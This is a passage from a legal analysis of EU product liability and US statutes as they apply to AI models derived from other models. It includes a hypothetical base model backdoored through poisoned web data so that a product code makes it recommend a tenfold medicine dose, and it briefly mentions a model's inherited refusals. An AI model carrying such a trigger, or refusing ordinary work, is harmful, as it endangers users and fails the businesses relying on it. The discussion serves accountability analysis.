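The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act and do not affect who must compensate an injured person. That depends largely on the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

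Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, whose text Lexaris reproduces, software is a product whether it runs on a device or as an online service, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a company might argue that a bare file of weights is only information. That argument becomes much weaker once somebody builds the file into working software, because the directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it.

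Under the directive, only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The imaginary business whose news service inherited R1's refusals would therefore get nothing. It would have to rely on contract or negligence, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that disclaims liability.

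A base model inside another company's product is a component. If it makes the product defective, its maker and the product's manufacturer are each liable to the injured person for the full amount and can then divide the cost between them. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that a small company supplying a software component can agree by contract that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it. DataGuidance explains that a company that puts its name on somebody else's product also counts as its manufacturer, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming the actual developer.

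Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

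This test is based on effects, so a fine-tune on 5,000 examples can satisfy it. But the modifier has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. That defence suits a tractor with new brakes and an old steering fault better than it suits a fine-tuned model, because training may have changed every weight slightly without disabling the backdoor. A developer who added a separate adapter is in a stronger position, because if the backdoor still works with the adapter removed, it was in a part that the developer did not change.

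### Evidence and presumptions

Someone hurt by a model's advice will rarely know how the company built the model. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. This resembles the shifting burden of proof in plant disputes.

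A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

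These rules make ancestry much less important to the injured person, who can sue the company whose product caused the harm without knowing which model the fault came from. Ancestry matters mainly afterwards, when that company tries to recover the money from its suppliers.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect arises from something still within its control, such as an update or the lack of a necessary one. It may also have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though individual countries can exclude that defence. A company therefore cannot rely on it just because it never looked for backdoors.

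### Free software and national laws

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify for this exemption. It is less clear whether a court would apply it to a large company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid services. Supply is generally commercial if the supplier charges for the software or takes users' personal data in exchange, but a company can benefit commercially from free weights without doing either.

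The AI Act has a different exemption for open models, which depends mainly on the licence. The Commission does not regard a licence as open-source if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission above 700 million monthly users. A model could therefore not qualify for the AI Act's exemption because of its licence and still be outside the liability directive because nobody supplied it commercially.

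A directive generally takes effect through national laws, which EU members have to pass by 9 December 2026. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky nevertheless tells small software businesses that they will be liable from 9 December, which is probably too early for Austria. A person cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law, and Austria's existing statute defines products as physical things. The courts must interpret that statute in line with the directive, but only as far as its wording allows.

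The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue a careless AI company under national law, including for some losses that product liability does not cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among companies that contribute to one product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October 2026 the centrist parties in the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules.

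### What licences and statutes count as a derived model

Company licences often define derivation more broadly than plant law does. Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models cover modified copies and any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. A model can therefore be a "Model Derivative" without inheriting any of Gemma's weights. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited developers from using its outputs to improve other language models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin the model's name with "Llama".

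Read literally, the naming rule would apply to AI2's OLMo 3, because its training data includes some prompts rewritten by Llama 3.1. But AI2 got those prompts through another dataset, and a licence normally binds only those who accept it. Licences are therefore a weak way to assign responsibility along a chain of developers. They also favour the companies that write them. Google and Meta claim a say over derived models while disclaiming liability for them, much as a breeder has rights over an EDV but no duties to the people who grow it.

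California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor any derivatives caused catastrophic harm. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on that duty as the developer of a new model. That compute threshold is 30 per cent of the one for the original model, close to the one-third the Commission later chose.

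New York's RAISE Act governs safety measures at companies that train the most advanced models. According to JD Supra, the December 2025 version applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Lawmakers rewrote the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act now follows California's definition of covered models. California's current statute has no clause on distillation, so New York appears to have dropped its own.

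| Text | Fine-tuned copy | Student trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 licence | Permitted | Prohibited if it is a language model |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Permitted, with "Llama" in the name | Same |
| Gemma 3 terms | Derivative | Derivative if meant to perform similarly |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Derivative, or a new model above the threshold | Not a derivative |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Covered if training exceeded 10²⁶ operations | Covered only if its own training did |

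California's definition adds together the computation used for the original training and for later fine-tuning. It is not clear whether this includes training by a different company. If it does, a start-up that slightly modified a very large open model would count as a frontier developer, though it would not become a provider under the EU's test. The consequences would be limited, because the act's additional obligations apply only to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computation.

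### One backdoor and four companies

Suppose a company releases the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example in 2027. Poisoned web pages in its training data have given it a backdoor. When a question contains a certain product code, the model recommends ten times the normal dose of a medicine. A small firm fine-tunes the model on 5 million tokens of medical text and sells the result. A repository hosts the files, and a pharmacy chain builds the fine-tuned model into an advice app under its own name. A customer types in the code, follows the advice and ends up in hospital. Assume this happens in a country that has put the liability directive into national law.

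| Company | Provider of the model under the AI Act? | Liable to the customer under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's maker | Yes | Yes, if it supplied the model commercially |
| Fine-tuner | No | Yes, unless it has a defence |
| Repository | No | Probably not |
| Pharmacy chain | No, but it is the provider of the app | Yes, unless it has a defence |

The customer would do best to sue the pharmacy chain, because a record of the conversation may be enough to show an obvious malfunction. The chain could argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner found most simple backdoors, so that defence might fail for a backdoor with a fixed response but succeed for a subtler one. A clinic that merely used the app with its patients would not be a manufacturer, so it would be liable only under ordinary negligence rules.

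After paying the customer, the chain would seek reimbursement from its suppliers. If it had waived that right against the small fine-tuning firm, it would have to pursue the base model's maker and prove that the backdoor was in the released file, survived the fine-tuning and did not come from later data. The maker could reply that it had supplied free software outside any commercial activity. If it had released the model before December 2026, it could also argue that the old directive applied to it, even though the new one covered the app.

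The repository is in the safest position. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model is the developer who uploads it, not the site that hosts it. According to the European Parliament's summary of the liability directive, online platforms can be liable for products sold on them, but that rule is aimed at sites where consumers buy from traders and could think the platform is the supplier. A site where developers download free files is quite different. The repository would lose much of this protection if it ran the model for paying customers or published a compressed copy under its own name.

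Now suppose the base model was clean and the fine-tuner's medical text contained the poison. The base model's maker can produce the original file, show that the backdoor does not work in it, and avoid liability. The fine-tuner is responsible for the whole fault, but its position under the AI Act is unchanged because it still used only a millionth of the computation that would make it a provider.

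### Where should responsibility lie?

One view is that the original developer should answer for inherited faults, because it can prevent them most cheaply. It chose the training data, which usually nobody else can inspect. If Alibaba finds and removes a backdoor in a Qwen model before release, none of the many developers who build on that model has to look for it. The original developer is also more likely to have the expertise to find a fault and the money to pay for the damage. If only later developers were liable, the original developer would have less reason to spend money on checking.

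This reasoning applies only to faults that exist at release. The original developer cannot foresee everything others will do to its model, and the Commission gave that as a reason for placing duties on those who heavily modify a systemic-risk model. Some faults cannot be found in the base model because they appear only after someone merges it with another model.

Others would hold the last modifier responsible. That company decides what the model is for, can test the version that people will use, and earns the money from it. An injured person can usually identify that company, but may not be able to identify anyone further up the supply chain. A company that knows it will have to pay also has reason to choose its base model carefully and demand guarantees from its supplier. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes how providers and licensees can use contracts to divide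 the AI Act's duties when responsibility shifts to the modifier.

However, many modifiers are small firms that download their base models for free, on terms they cannot negotiate. They have no access to the training data, and existing scanners can miss a backdoor even when used properly. Making such a firm solely responsible may leave the injured person with a claim against a company that has no money. It also lets a large developer avoid the cost of its own mistakes by leaving others to sell the finished products.

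The remaining option is to divide responsibility according to what each company controlled and what it knew or could have found out. The base model's maker would answer for its training data and for failing to pass on warnings, the fine-tuner for its additions, and the pharmacy chain for testing the app. This fits the technical evidence best, since a fault can have several causes and each company can check only some of them. It also avoids having to decide whether a model has changed enough to count as new, which is hard to judge from a similarity score or a computation threshold.

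But dividing responsibility can leave an injured customer facing four companies that all blame one another, which is known as the problem of "many hands". The EU directive largely avoids this by letting the customer recover full compensation from any liable company and leaving the companies to argue over their shares. That seems better than a rule that picks one company in advance. It also spares the customer a rule like the one in plant law that makes breeders pursue growers before sellers.

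### Developers who release their weights

Liability for inherited faults worries developers of open models most. They cannot recall a file once people have copied it, they do not know who uses it, and they may earn nothing from it. A popular model can have thousands of descendants, any of which might end up in a medical product the original developer never foresaw. If the developer had to answer for all of them, the safe choice would be to stop publishing weights. Outsiders could then no longer inspect models, including with the weight comparisons and backdoor scans that help trace faults.

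Responsibility for the released file need not extend to everything others do with it. A developer who can show, with a dated hash and the original weights, that the fault was absent at release should not have to pay for it. The directive already works roughly this way, and it exempts non-commercial releases altogether. Developers who release a model's weights also have more reason to test it beforehand because they cannot recall it, whereas a company that runs a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

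This reply is less convincing for faults discovered later. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update while the product remains within its control, and the directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates. An open developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and the correction will not reach models that others have already fine-tuned from the old weights. It would be reasonable to require a commercial developer to publish the correction and a clear warning, and leave the makers of derived models to act on them. Those makers can do so only if they know which base model they used, and most models on Hugging Face do not name one.
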